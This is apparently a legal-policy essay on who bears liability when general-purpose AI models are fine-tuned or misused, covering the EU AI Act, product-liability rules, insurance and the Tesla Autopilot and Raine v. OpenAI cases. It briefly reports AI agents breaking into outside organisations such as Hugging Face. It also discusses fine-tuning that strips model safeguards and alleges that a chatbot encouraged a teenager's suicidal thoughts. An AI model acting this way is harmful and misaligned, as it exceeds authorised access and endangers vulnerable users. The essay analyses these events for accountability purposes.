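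It is also hard to say how serious a risk must be before a company counts as a model provider. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an industrial maintenance assistant that retrieves outdated manuals, leading to workers getting hurt. They would not treat the company as a model provider, because the fault lies in the system and not the model, and they think negligence law gives the company enough reason to choose the right manuals. For document retrieval, they would reserve provider status for truly catastrophic consequences. This fits the layer principle, but a review that allows for possible deaths without triggering provider duties needs a clearer threshold than "major risk".

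Hacker and Holweg argue for extending the Act's rule on rebranding so that a company becomes a model provider if it puts its own name on a general-purpose model, even if only its own staff use it. An assistant called "PromptCompany-GPT" would make the fictional Prompt Company a provider, while an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" would not. The rule is easy to follow and stops companies from benefiting from a trusted brand without accepting responsibility. But it fits poorly with the view that each party answers for what it changed, because the company would answer for how it presented the model without having changed the model itself.

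### Finding which layer caused the harm

Liability by layer depends on tracing a harm to its source. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model and running the same tests on both versions. If the original does not produce the harmful output to a statistically significant extent, they attribute the harm to the modification, and only the modifier is liable. If the unmodified model already fails in this way, the original provider is liable. If both contribute, the victim can claim the full amount from either.

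In case C, the hospital could run both versions of the triage tool on 1,000 past patients whose outcomes it knows. Suppose the original gives a dangerously low score to two of them and the retrained version to ten. Retraining then appears to account for most of the errors, but not all. A smaller test could easily miss the original's errors. If the original's true error rate is 2 in 1,000, a test on 200 patients has about a 67 per cent chance of finding none (0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67), which would make the software company look blameless. Detecting rare failures requires large tests, which favours the party that can afford them.

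To make the comparison possible, Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit original versions of their models. If a developer did not take part, a court could presume that its model was defective or that the developer was at fault. The developer could rebut this with its own documentation, or by showing the evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. The presumption would need new legislation. It would change the outcome of many disputes, because a developer that withdraws an old model version can otherwise leave whoever modified it with no original to compare against.

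Comparison works poorly where the fault comes from the combination of layers. Suppose the original model refuses to rank patients whose vital signs are missing. The software firm fine-tunes it on complete records, which contain no such refusals, and the model stops refusing. The original passes the test, so the software firm would bear the whole liability. But if almost any fine-tuning would have removed the refusal, the chatbot company could have fixed the weakness once for all its customers. Hacker and Holweg partly allow for this. They would still hold the original provider responsible if it failed to give adequate instructions or warn about known limitations, and they accept that a provider may have to guard against foreseeable alterations. A developer would then be responsible for not disclosing that its safeguards are fragile if it knew, but might avoid responsibility if it had never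 checked them.

Schnurr's case of four linked hospital systems is harder to settle on this view, because each vendor stayed within the conditions its own system was assessed for. No system is defective by itself, so responsibility has to attach to the connections between them, which no single vendor controls.

Under national negligence law, Hacker and Holweg would require each party to do what is possible and reasonable given its control over the system. They draw on a 2013 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to take reasonable steps once it learned of harmful autocomplete suggestions, even though software had generated them. In one dispute over the feature, Google had suggested the word "prostitute" after the name of the then president's wife. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the 2013 standard to companies that fine-tune language models or provide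 them to others.

It is better to base liability on what each party controlled than on what it changed. In the paediatric version of case A, a strict rule that each party answers only for its changes would clear the software company, which changed nothing after the sale. If liability depends on control, a defender of the view can hold the company responsible for the missing age check and the hospital responsible for scoring children. This brings the view close to the rule on foreseeable use, except that each party would bear only its own part unless both contributed to the same harm.

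The compute threshold does not determine liability. The Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to other EU laws, including those on liability. Hacker and Holweg want the law to treat a "new provider" under the AI Act as a "new manufacturer" under the Product Liability Directive if the directive's other conditions are met. The software firm in the variant of case D could be far below the one-third threshold and still be a manufacturer, because it sells the triage assistant as its own product.

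The directive does not cover discrimination, so it needs separate treatment. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a chatbot that assesses eligibility for car insurance and treats some groups unfairly. They would hold the original provider liable only if its unmodified model discriminates in the same or a very similar way. The victim could then sue the original provider, the customiser or the insurer that uses the chatbot, and the original provider would have to reimburse the customiser or insurer in full for anything they paid. If the bias came from the fine-tuning data, the original provider would owe nothing.

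### The gap below the line

Most modifiers will never use a third of the compute used to train the original model. Orrick points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must update the model's documentation in these cases, and that fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks. Possibly nobody has this duty. Orrick thinks they imply that the original provider remains responsible. That is the opposite of the layer principle, because the original provider did not make the change. It may not even know about the modification.

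Orrick advises model companies to close the gap by contract, with customers agreeing to report modifications, supply documentation, accept audits and pay for updated disclosures. Such clauses suit commercial models but could endanger the exemption for open-source ones, which depends on a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model freely. The Commission accepts only proportionate, safety-oriented restrictions in such licences, and it is unclear whether a duty to report every modification would qualify.

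The Commission defends the high threshold as a way to support innovation. One of its spokespeople told The Stack, a technology news site, that many European businesses modify existing models rather than develop their own, and that those making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". The argument has some weight, since requiring a technical file from a firm that tunes a model to write in its house style would do little for the firm or the public.

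Defenders can also reply that other rules cover the serious cases. The software firm with the triage assistant is the provider of a high-risk system however much compute it used, so it must test the assistant on emergency patients and document the training data. The missing model documentation would then matter much less. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own API, the model company may keep control of the parameters. The Commission says this control can be important in deciding who made the modification, so the model company might have to answer for it.

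These replies do not help with modified models that are dangerous but not high-risk in the Act's sense. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, so the deployer's duties in Article 26 do not apply. The original developer did not do the fine-tuning, and if the organisation is not a model provider, nobody has to carry out the safety evaluations that the Act would otherwise require. A rule based only on compute would miss this case, because the organisation would use very little. The Commission could still apply the broader test in its guidelines, which is whether systemic risk has significantly changed, and it should say explicitly that small modifications can meet that test.

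### Whether to regulate modifiers directly

Williams and colleagues, writing before the Commission published its guidelines, compare three policies towards modifiers, whom they call downstream developers.

| Policy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Put duties on modifiers | Regulators can act directly against a risky modification | Thousands of varied firms, many without the access or expertise to assess the original model |
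| Make model companies guard against modifications | Few, well-resourced companies to supervise | They cannot predict every modification and may ban useful ones |
| Rely on liability law and voluntary guidance | No new burden on small firms | Victims struggle to prove fault, and guidance may go unread |

Under the second policy, model companies could test how easily others can remove their safeguards, check customers before allowing fine-tuning, or leave a safety margin in their assessments to allow for likely modifications. A regulator might make them block fine-tuning above 10 per cent of the original compute unless they carry out further checks. Few of these measures work for open models, because the developer loses control once anyone can download the parameters. A company could also evade rules that bind only model companies by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it may not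 do itself.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on model companies, and adding duties for some modifiers only if evidence of harm from modified models accumulates. They found verifiable examples of such harm "surprisingly scarce" in early 2025, though they thought this might be because harm is difficult to trace to a modification. The later rule they sketch would cover a modifier of a regulated model that knowingly altered its safeguards, or had other reasons to believe the modification created unacceptable risk. Those reasons could include a warning from the model company, a large increase in the model's ability in a dangerous field, or heavy use of compute. The modifier would have to register with an authority and show that the risk was acceptable or that it had reduced the risk.

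For the compute indicator, they suggest starting very high, for example at 10 per cent of the threshold that brings a model under regulation. With the EU's systemic-risk threshold, that would be 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Commission's line for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The software firm's run of 10²¹ would still be a thousand times too small, so in practice the rule would depend on its other criteria.

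This proposal handles deliberate changes better than accidental ones. A firm that removes a model's refusals on purpose would meet the criteria, but one that weakens them unintentionally would have no reason to suspect it had done so unless the model company had warned of the danger or someone had tested the result. Holding modifiers responsible therefore requires that model companies have a duty to share that information, and Article 53 of the AI Act already provides a basis for one.

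### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Those powers let the Commission evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

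*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that more than thirty providers received requests. The requests are directed at those who develop a model or place it on the market, not at small firms that build on one through an API. A modifier that crossed the one-third threshold would belong to the first group.

Some of the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern what happens downstream. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews report, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, as saying that the requests cover "monitoring how models are used". The requests followed incidents in which the companies' own agents broke into outside organisations, so they do not test the rules on modifiers. But they suggest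 that the AI Office expects a model company to keep track of its model after others start using it.

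## The view that one party should compensate the victim first

When each party answers only for its own layer, a victim who sues usually has to find out which layer failed. Suppose the triage assistant that a software firm built on a general-purpose chatbot gives a low score to a woman with chest pain, who then has a heart attack in the waiting room. The hospital blames the firm's training records, the firm blames the chatbot company's model, and the chatbot company says a nurse should have checked the score. All three explanations are plausible. If her loss is €20,000 and an expert comparison of the model, the fine-tuned version and the hospital's records costs €25,000, she has little reason to sue, even if one of the three owes her the money.

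On a fourth view, one party should compensate the victim straight away and then recover what it can from the others. Businesses that have the records and deal with more than one accident then argue over the causes. A hospital that has paid ten such claims can afford an expert report that would not have been worth the cost to a single patient.

The Product Liability Directive partly provides for this, but only for a patient who can prove a defect, and not against a hospital that merely used the product.

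### Losses that existing rules miss

Under recital 24 of the European Union's directive, pure economic loss, infringements of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves lead to liability. Pure economic loss is money lost without any injury or property damage, such as the extra interest someone pays after a credit-scoring system wrongly scores them too low. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) explains that only natural persons can be compensated under the directive, so a hospital that cancels a week of operations because its software failed cannot claim for its own loss.

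These gaps coincide with many of the AI Act's high-risk uses. In recruitment, education and credit, a bad score usually deprives someone of a job, a place or a loan without physically injuring them. For example, Schnurr's retailer used a tool for screening applicants on its own staff. An employee whom the tool wrongly passes over for promotion loses salary, and a woman passed over because it ranks women lower also suffers discrimination. The directive covers neither loss. Other EU law fills part of the gap. Once a worker shows facts that suggest discrimination, equality law requires the employer to disprove it, and data-protection law gives a right to compensation for unlawful handling of personal data. A score that is wrong but not biased is harder to claim for under either law.

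That leaves national fault rules. The victim must normally prove the damage, the defendant's fault and the causal link between them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence liability directive* (2023). In case A, the parents could show the hospital's fault fairly easily, because it ignored the age limit in the manual. They would also have to show that ordinary triage would have got their child to a doctor in time. To claim against the software company, they would have to identify a careless decision in the design of a product they have never seen. Some member states have strict liability for hazardous activities, and a court might apply it to AI, but the result would vary by country.

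### The withdrawn directive

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was a proposal to make fault easier to prove in claims outside contract. It accompanied the revision of the product-liability rules. It would not have created a single defendant or removed the need to show fault.

Under Article 3, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence if the victim had a plausible claim and had already asked for the evidence without success. According to the text on EU Monitor, if the defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. The order could have covered the hospital's records as well as the software company's.

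Under Article 4, a court would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's breach and the AI system's output, unless the defendant rebutted it, if three conditions were met. The first, according to McCormick's (2022) barrister's note *New EU liability rules on AI*, was that the defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the damage. It also had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output, and the victim had to prove that the output caused the damage. A user's failure to follow the instructions counted as a breach, so the Commission had departures from the assessed conditions in mind.

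The proposal would still have done little for the patients in the four cases. Recital 15 excluded damage that follows from a human assessment when the AI system only gave information or advice. A nurse reviews the scores in case C and doctors decide on discharge in case B, so the hospital could have argued that the directive did not apply. The patients could have answered that a nurse who accepts every score is not making an assessment. In the version of case A without a nurse, the exclusion would not apply, but neither would the presumption. Dropping the review is a breach, but it does not influence the output, because the software gives the same score whether or not anyone checks it.

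The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Sasdelli, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, attributes the decision to a lack of agreement and calls for simpler digital rules. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes a Liberal member of the Parliament who had heard from many stakeholders that "there is no known case" outside existing law. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the file, replied that Europe had 27 liability laws and might benefit from combining them. In May the internal market committee rejected the proposal as premature by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that existing law is enough, because people who cannot prove a claim rarely bring one.

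The European Commission then formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In December the Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, Digital Policy Alert reported.

### The Parliament's 2025 study

Between the announcement and the withdrawal, the same committee received a study it had commissioned, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025). The study argued that adopting the proposal unchanged would be worse than dropping it, because adoption would leave 27 sets of fault rules in place and make it harder to pass anything better later.

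Bertolini also criticizes the revised Product Liability Directive, arguing that its test for a defect comes close to asking whether the maker was careless. The 1985 rules led to few lawsuits and even fewer successful ones. Bertolini expects the new rules to do only slightly better, because obtaining evidence still requires expensive litigation and the new presumptions mostly put into law what courts were already doing.

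Bertolini also argues that a product is defective if it is unsafe, not if it merely performs poorly. On this reading, an MRI scanner that injures a patient with an abnormal magnetic field is defective, but software that overlooks a lesion in the image is not. This reading would defeat most claims over a triage score, but it is probably too narrow, because a device whose poor performance endangers the patient is unsafe in the ordinary sense. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice applied the old directive to pacemakers and defibrillators that might fail to deliver treatment when a patient needed it.

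Bertolini instead proposes strict liability for high-risk AI systems, under which a single operator pays the victim first. The operator is whoever controls the system and benefits economically from it, which in practice means the last party in contact with the victim. Bertolini prefers a second version because it uses the AI Act's own roles. In that version, the provider pays when the victim was using its product, and the deployer pays when a professional was using the system on the victim. The hospital was treating the patient in all four cases, so it would pay first in each, provided the system was high-risk. The only firm defence would be force majeure, an extraordinary event outside the operator's control, although Bertolini is open to an exception for reckless victims.

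| Rule | Who pays the victim | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|
| National fault rules | Whoever was at fault | Damage, fault and causal link |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | Damage, defect and causal link, with some presumptions |
| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | Whoever was at fault | As under national rules, but with a presumed link between fault and output |
| Bertolini's proposal | Operator of a high-risk system | Damage, and that the system caused it |

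A similar proposal by the Parliament in 2020 would have made several operators jointly and severally liable. Bertolini objects that joint liability helps only after a court has established that each defendant is responsible for something. In the study's example, a man with AI-controlled artificial arms dies when his car leaves the road. He may have steered badly, the arms may have misread his nerve signals, or someone may have done the maintenance badly, and perhaps only one of these happened. If the law instead made every operator liable whatever the cause, each would have to insure against the whole risk, and customers would pay for the same cover several times.

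The proposal's weak point is that it covers only high-risk systems. Bertolini acknowledges that the AI Act's classification leaves room for doubt, and wants an official procedure to settle it in advance. The chatbot in case D has been through no such procedure, so the patient's lawyer would have to argue about what the chatbot company said in its marketing before knowing whether strict liability applied. The proposal is meant to prevent this sort of preliminary dispute.

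### The October 2026 debate

On 22 October 2026, the centrist groups that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to bring back liability rules during a Parliament debate on the global governance of AI. The Socialists called the withdrawal of the directive a mistake and asked the Commission to reintroduce it, according to *S&Ds on AI governance*, a press release the S&D Group issued that day. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies with the makers of exploding phone chargers, who have to pay for the damage. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she wants an act that also covers testing and development. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued shortly before the debate that fines punish companies without compensating anyone, and that fault and causation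 are hard to prove when a system acts autonomously.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped lead the Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which do not yet apply. She also warned that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed national governments, whose "big reluctance" had made agreement unlikely, and said the AI Act and the new product rules already cover some aspects of liability. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports both positions. The division does not follow party lines exactly. Voss, from Kokalari's political family, called for liability requirements in the same debate, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) lists him among the members who see gaps in the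 law.

The phone charger is a poor example of what is missing, because the new product rules already cover injuries caused by software much as they cover injuries caused by a charger. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in the summer, Hugging Face would have had no claim under the product rules, because it is a company and the model was not yet on the market.

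Kokalari has a reasonable case for waiting on the ordinary high-risk uses. Once a hospital has a legal duty to follow the instructions, a patient who shows that it ignored them can prove fault more easily in a national court, and nobody yet knows how well the product rules will work. But the AI Act contains no right to compensation, so applying it in full will not close the gaps in compensation for financial loss or for companies. The wait would also be long, since the main high-risk duties start in December 2027 and lawsuits take years after that. Bertolini warns that national solutions will become harder to change in the meantime, as Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving has begun to.

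### Whether the parties would still take care

Making one party pay first may make the others careless. If the software company always paid first, a hospital could score children and leave the company to recover the money from it. If the hospital pays first, as Bertolini proposes, it has a strong reason to respect the age limit, but the company may become careless, because it bears the cost of a missing age check only if the hospital recovers its money.

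Bertolini is not very worried by this, because the study finds no evidence that product liability raises spending on safety and attributes most of the effect to safety regulation and reputation. But Bertolini also expects safer products to win customers through lower insurance costs, and cites earlier work suggesting that the choice of liable party could affect whether driverless cars keep a steering wheel. If so, that choice can presumably also affect whether a triage tool has an age check.

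Recovering the money from the company therefore matters, and it is harder than Bertolini suggests. The study describes deployers combining many claims and suing the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. But the directive protects only natural persons, so a hospital that has paid €600,000 to an injured child cannot use it to sue for its own loss. The hospital can sue under the directive only if national law or a contract has transferred the child's claim to it. Otherwise it has to rely on national recourse rules or its contract with the company.

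Strict liability could also discourage a hospital from using a tool that helps patients. Suppose 100 patients a year arrive with a dangerous infection. Nurses working alone miss 15, and patients can prove carelessness in 3 of those cases. With the tool, nurses miss only 10. The hospital paid 3 patients under fault rules before it had the tool, but under strict liability it could have to pay all 10, even though 5 fewer people were harmed. Bertolini answers that businesses pass such costs on through prices, but a public hospital with a fixed budget cannot easily do this.

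One solution would be to make the deployer strictly liable only when it has departed from the assessed conditions. In case A, the hospital would then have to compensate the child without further proof of fault, but a hospital that followed the manual would remain under the ordinary rules. The patient would have to prove the departure, which in case A requires only the child's date of birth and a page of the manual. The drawback is that a patient harmed by a tool used correctly would be no better off than today.

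### Whether insurers can price the risk

Bertolini's proposal depends on insurance, because an operator that must pay regardless of what happened will want to turn an uncertain loss into a yearly premium. In Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, accepts that companies would probably need insurance under the withdrawn proposal, but cites a Commission figure that 85 per cent of products and services sold in the EU already have it. The figure does not show how many of those policies would cover a mistake by an AI system.

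Unrelated accidents are easy to insure. In the earlier example of 500 hospitals, they cost €600 per hospital a year. Shared software can also cause many accidents at once. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a faulty update harms one patient in each of those hospitals, at €600,000 a patient. That would cost €300 million, which adds €6,000 to each hospital's average yearly cost and requires the insurer to hold far more money in reserve. The Parliament's 2020 proposal combined compulsory insurance with a limit of €2 million for death or injury. Bertolini opposes such limits because one sum cannot suit both a smart-home device and a driverless car, but without them insurers would find large claims harder to price.

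The insurance industry has moved both to exclude AI risks and to cover them. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI from general liability policies. Such a clause would affect the chatbot in case D, but probably not a tool that only returns a score. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays when an AI product performs worse than it did in an initial assessment.

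Cover of this last type is least useful when a hospital uses a system outside the assessed conditions. The insurer can price errors on adults from the provider's test results, but it has no figures for children, so it may exclude that use or cover the hospital only if it follows the manual. The patient's compensation would then depend on whether the hospital can pay. EU motor insurance law deals with a similar problem by barring insurers from refusing an injured third party's claim because the driver had no licence. A rule that makes one party pay first would probably need the same protection, and careful hospitals would then bear part of the cost through their premiums.

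## Whether warnings and usage terms protect the provider

In case A, the triage company's instructions limited its tool to adults, but the hospital scored a child anyway. People who would hold whoever changes the use responsible consider that limit nearly decisive, while those who would hold the maker liable for foreseeable uses treat it as one fact among several. EU law contains both positions. The AI Act's duties depend on the provider's stated limits, but under the Product Liability Directive a warning cannot make a defective product safe, and the Commission's draft guidelines discount terms of service that the provider's marketing contradicts. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply and the new liability rules are only now taking effect, so the best evidence on how courts treat such limits comes from the United States, where courts have dealt with ignored manuals for decades and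 recently with driver-assistance software, chatbots and a hiring tool.

### American rules on misuse and warnings

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. Judge Beth Bloom set out Florida's rules in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling in a case against Tesla. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Misuse therefore does not defeat a claim if the manufacturer could have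 foreseen it, but a manufacturer does not have to make a product that cannot injure anyone.

A separate duty to warn extends to some unintended uses, but not to dangers that are obvious or already known to the user. A warning has to include the consequences. Florida courts treat a message that tells people how to use a product, but doesn't mention injury or death, as an instruction and not a warning. People who never read a warning normally cannot complain that it was poorly worded, unless they missed it through the manufacturer's fault, for example because the manufacturer hid it where few would find it.

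American lawyers have long disagreed about whether a good warning excuses a dangerous design. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practitioners, publishes summaries of tort law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Under a comment in its 1965 Restatement, a product was not defective if it carried a warning and was safe when people followed the warning. The Institute reversed this in the 1998 version, under which a warning does not substitute for a reasonably safe design. The triage company would probably win case A under the 1965 comment, because the tool is safe for hospitals that use it only for adults. Under the 1998 version, the court would ask why the software accepted the age of a six-year-old.

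The "learned intermediary" doctrine often applies when a professional stands between the maker and the victim. A maker of prescription drugs or medical devices can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who then decides what suits the patient. The triage company could argue that it told the hospital about the age limit and had no means of telling the child's parents. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody warned the family, but a much weaker one to the complaint that the tool should have been designed with an age check. The argument also assumes that the informed professional makes the decision, but a nurse on a night shift may never have seen a manual that the hospital's purchasing department received.

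Component suppliers have some protection too. Under the 1998 Restatement, the seller of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the seller took a substantial part in building it into a product and that integration made the product defective. The chatbot company whose model a software firm built into a triage assistant would have a reasonable defence if it only sold access to it, but a weaker one if its engineers helped the firm adapt the model for emergency departments.

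Most states let a jury divide fault among everyone who contributed to an injury. A victim who was partly at fault receives less, and in many states receives nothing if they were more than half at fault. States differ on whether a defendant who can pay must also cover the shares of others.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2019 George McGee bought a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a set of features that steers the car within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The industry classifies Autopilot as a "Level 2" system, so the driver must watch the road and remain in control. Tesla's owner's manual limited the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver" and warned of serious injury or death, but the car let drivers switch Autopilot on elsewhere.

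On 25 April 2019 McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, a two-lane rural road with almost no lighting. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour and overrode the cruise control's limit of 45. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car gave no audible alert and did not brake. It drove through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died and he was seriously injured.

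McGee accepted much of the blame. He told the emergency operator that he had not been looking, and later testified that he knew he had to react to stop signs himself. He had not read the manual, and he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. In the three months he had owned the car, the system had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, put the car in park, and set off again with Autopilot on.

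Fortune (2025) reported before the trial that Tesla said it expects drivers to follow the warnings and the manual. Tesla asked Judge Bloom to decide the main claims without a jury, arguing that everyone knows the danger of driving without looking. She replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She said reasonable people could disagree about whether that danger was obvious, given the name "Autopilot" and public claims by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the system was safer than a human driver.

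Bloom then considered Tesla's warnings. The messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention the risk of injury, so she considered them closer to instructions than warnings. She thought the manual's warnings appeared "accurate, clear, and unambiguous", and McGee's failure to read them would normally have ended that part of the claim. But the manual was available only through the car's touchscreen, and an expert for the victims testified that drivers had difficulty finding the warnings there. Bloom left the jury to decide whether the warnings were adequate and whether the design was defective.

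In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it.

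Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July 2026 Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). No ruling had appeared by early December. The table shows what Tesla would pay for the same losses under three rules.

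| Rule | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment under appeal | $42.6 million (33% of about $129 million) | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times compensation | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| New EU product-liability rules, if the car was defective | About $129 million | None | About $129 million |

In the last row, Tesla would owe the victims everything McGee had not already paid them, and could then try to recover his share from him. The American judgment is larger only because of punitive damages. Without them, Tesla would pay about a third of what it could owe under the EU rules.

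### A limit the product did not enforce

The victims alleged that the car's design was faulty because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for, monitored their attention poorly, and did not brake for hazards outside its lane. The allegation about roads matters most for AI systems in general, because it concerns a condition that the maker had written down and relied on users to follow.

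Enforcing the restriction seems to have been feasible. The cruise control already applied its 45 mph limit only away from highways, so Tesla's software could distinguish between kinds of road, but it used this only to cap the car's speed, not to prevent automatic steering. According to the victims, Cadillac's system could not operate outside the conditions it was designed for. They also pointed out that in 2017 the American agency that investigates transport accidents had recommended that Tesla and other carmakers build in such limits. An age check in the triage tool would be at least as feasible.

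Business groups argue the opposite to the appeal court in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They say that location restrictions and camera monitoring were not the industry custom in 2019, so ordinary buyers would not have expected them. They also argue that offering one safety feature should not make a maker liable for leaving out others, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. Braking for hazards outside the lane, they say, would have caused false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions.

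The point about false alarms is fair, but it concerns braking. A car that does not steer itself on an excluded road creates no comparable hazard, although it inconveniences people who have been using the feature there without trouble. The industry custom argument carries some weight under Florida law, which judges a design by the state of the art when the product was made, but the victims' evidence about Cadillac shows the technology existed.

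Tesla's better argument was that Autopilot did not cause the crash. The victims' own experts accepted that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it. The victims replied that the system had made him complacent. Bloom considered this enough for a jury, since the defect has to be only a substantial cause of the injury, not the sole one. At that stage she also had to take the evidence in the light most favourable to the victims, so her order decides only what a jury could reasonably find.

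The verdict is limited evidence because it binds no other court and the jury heard several theories at once. Marquette's commentator, a critic of Tesla, infers that the jurors accepted the arguments about excluded roads and driver monitoring, but they may also have reacted to Musk's claims or to suggestions that Tesla had deleted crash data. An Eleventh Circuit ruling on the design claim would carry much more weight, although the Florida Supreme Court has final authority over Florida law.

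Who the victims were also mattered. Most earlier lawsuits over fatal Autopilot crashes came from the drivers' families, and a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would have received nothing in most states, as Marquette University Law School points out. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders and had not ignored any warning. A manual therefore protects a maker much better against the person meant to read it than against bystanders, and the patients in cases A to D are all bystanders in this sense.

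Warnings may also count for more when a court is considering punitive damages. Stephen Banner died in 2019 when his Tesla drove under a lorry's trailer in Florida. The trial judge in the state case over his death would have let jurors hear that the warnings in the manual and a click-through agreement were inadequate, and allowed a claim for punitive damages (InsideEVs' *Judge Finds Reasonable Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew Autopilot Was Defective*). A state appeal court reversed the punitive damages ruling in 2025, and the business groups cite that decision against the $200 million award.

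### Usage terms in the chatbot cases

Chatbot companies rely on usage terms, which a user accepts by opening an account. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide that April, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts. They bring claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In its answer, OpenAI denied causing the death and argued that Adam had misused the service. Its terms required people under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited use for self-harm and attempts to get around safeguards.

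No court has accepted or rejected that argument in any ruling reported so far. In the San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* with eleven other cases against OpenAI for joint handling and paused them until a judge was assigned to the whole group. The pause covered challenges to the pleadings, in which OpenAI could have argued that ChatGPT is not a product. Lawyers for seven plaintiffs had requested the grouping. They alleged that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable testing and designed it to foster emotional dependency, for example by remembering intimate details and affirming whatever users felt. These remain allegations. A complaint shows which theories lawyers think are worth trying, and a judge who lets it proceed decides only that the law would allow a remedy if the alleged facts were true.

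If a court does consider the usage terms, OpenAI will probably struggle to rely on them alone. California treats misuse as a complete defence only if it was both so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and the sole cause of the harm. A sixteen-year-old using a popular chatbot without asking his parents is not extraordinary. The terms may still reduce what a company pays, because a jury can consider the user's own conduct, and they could matter more if an adult deliberately bypassed a safeguard. The plaintiffs in *Raine* are relying on the consumer-expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), so much of the argument will probably be about what ordinary users expect a chatbot to do.

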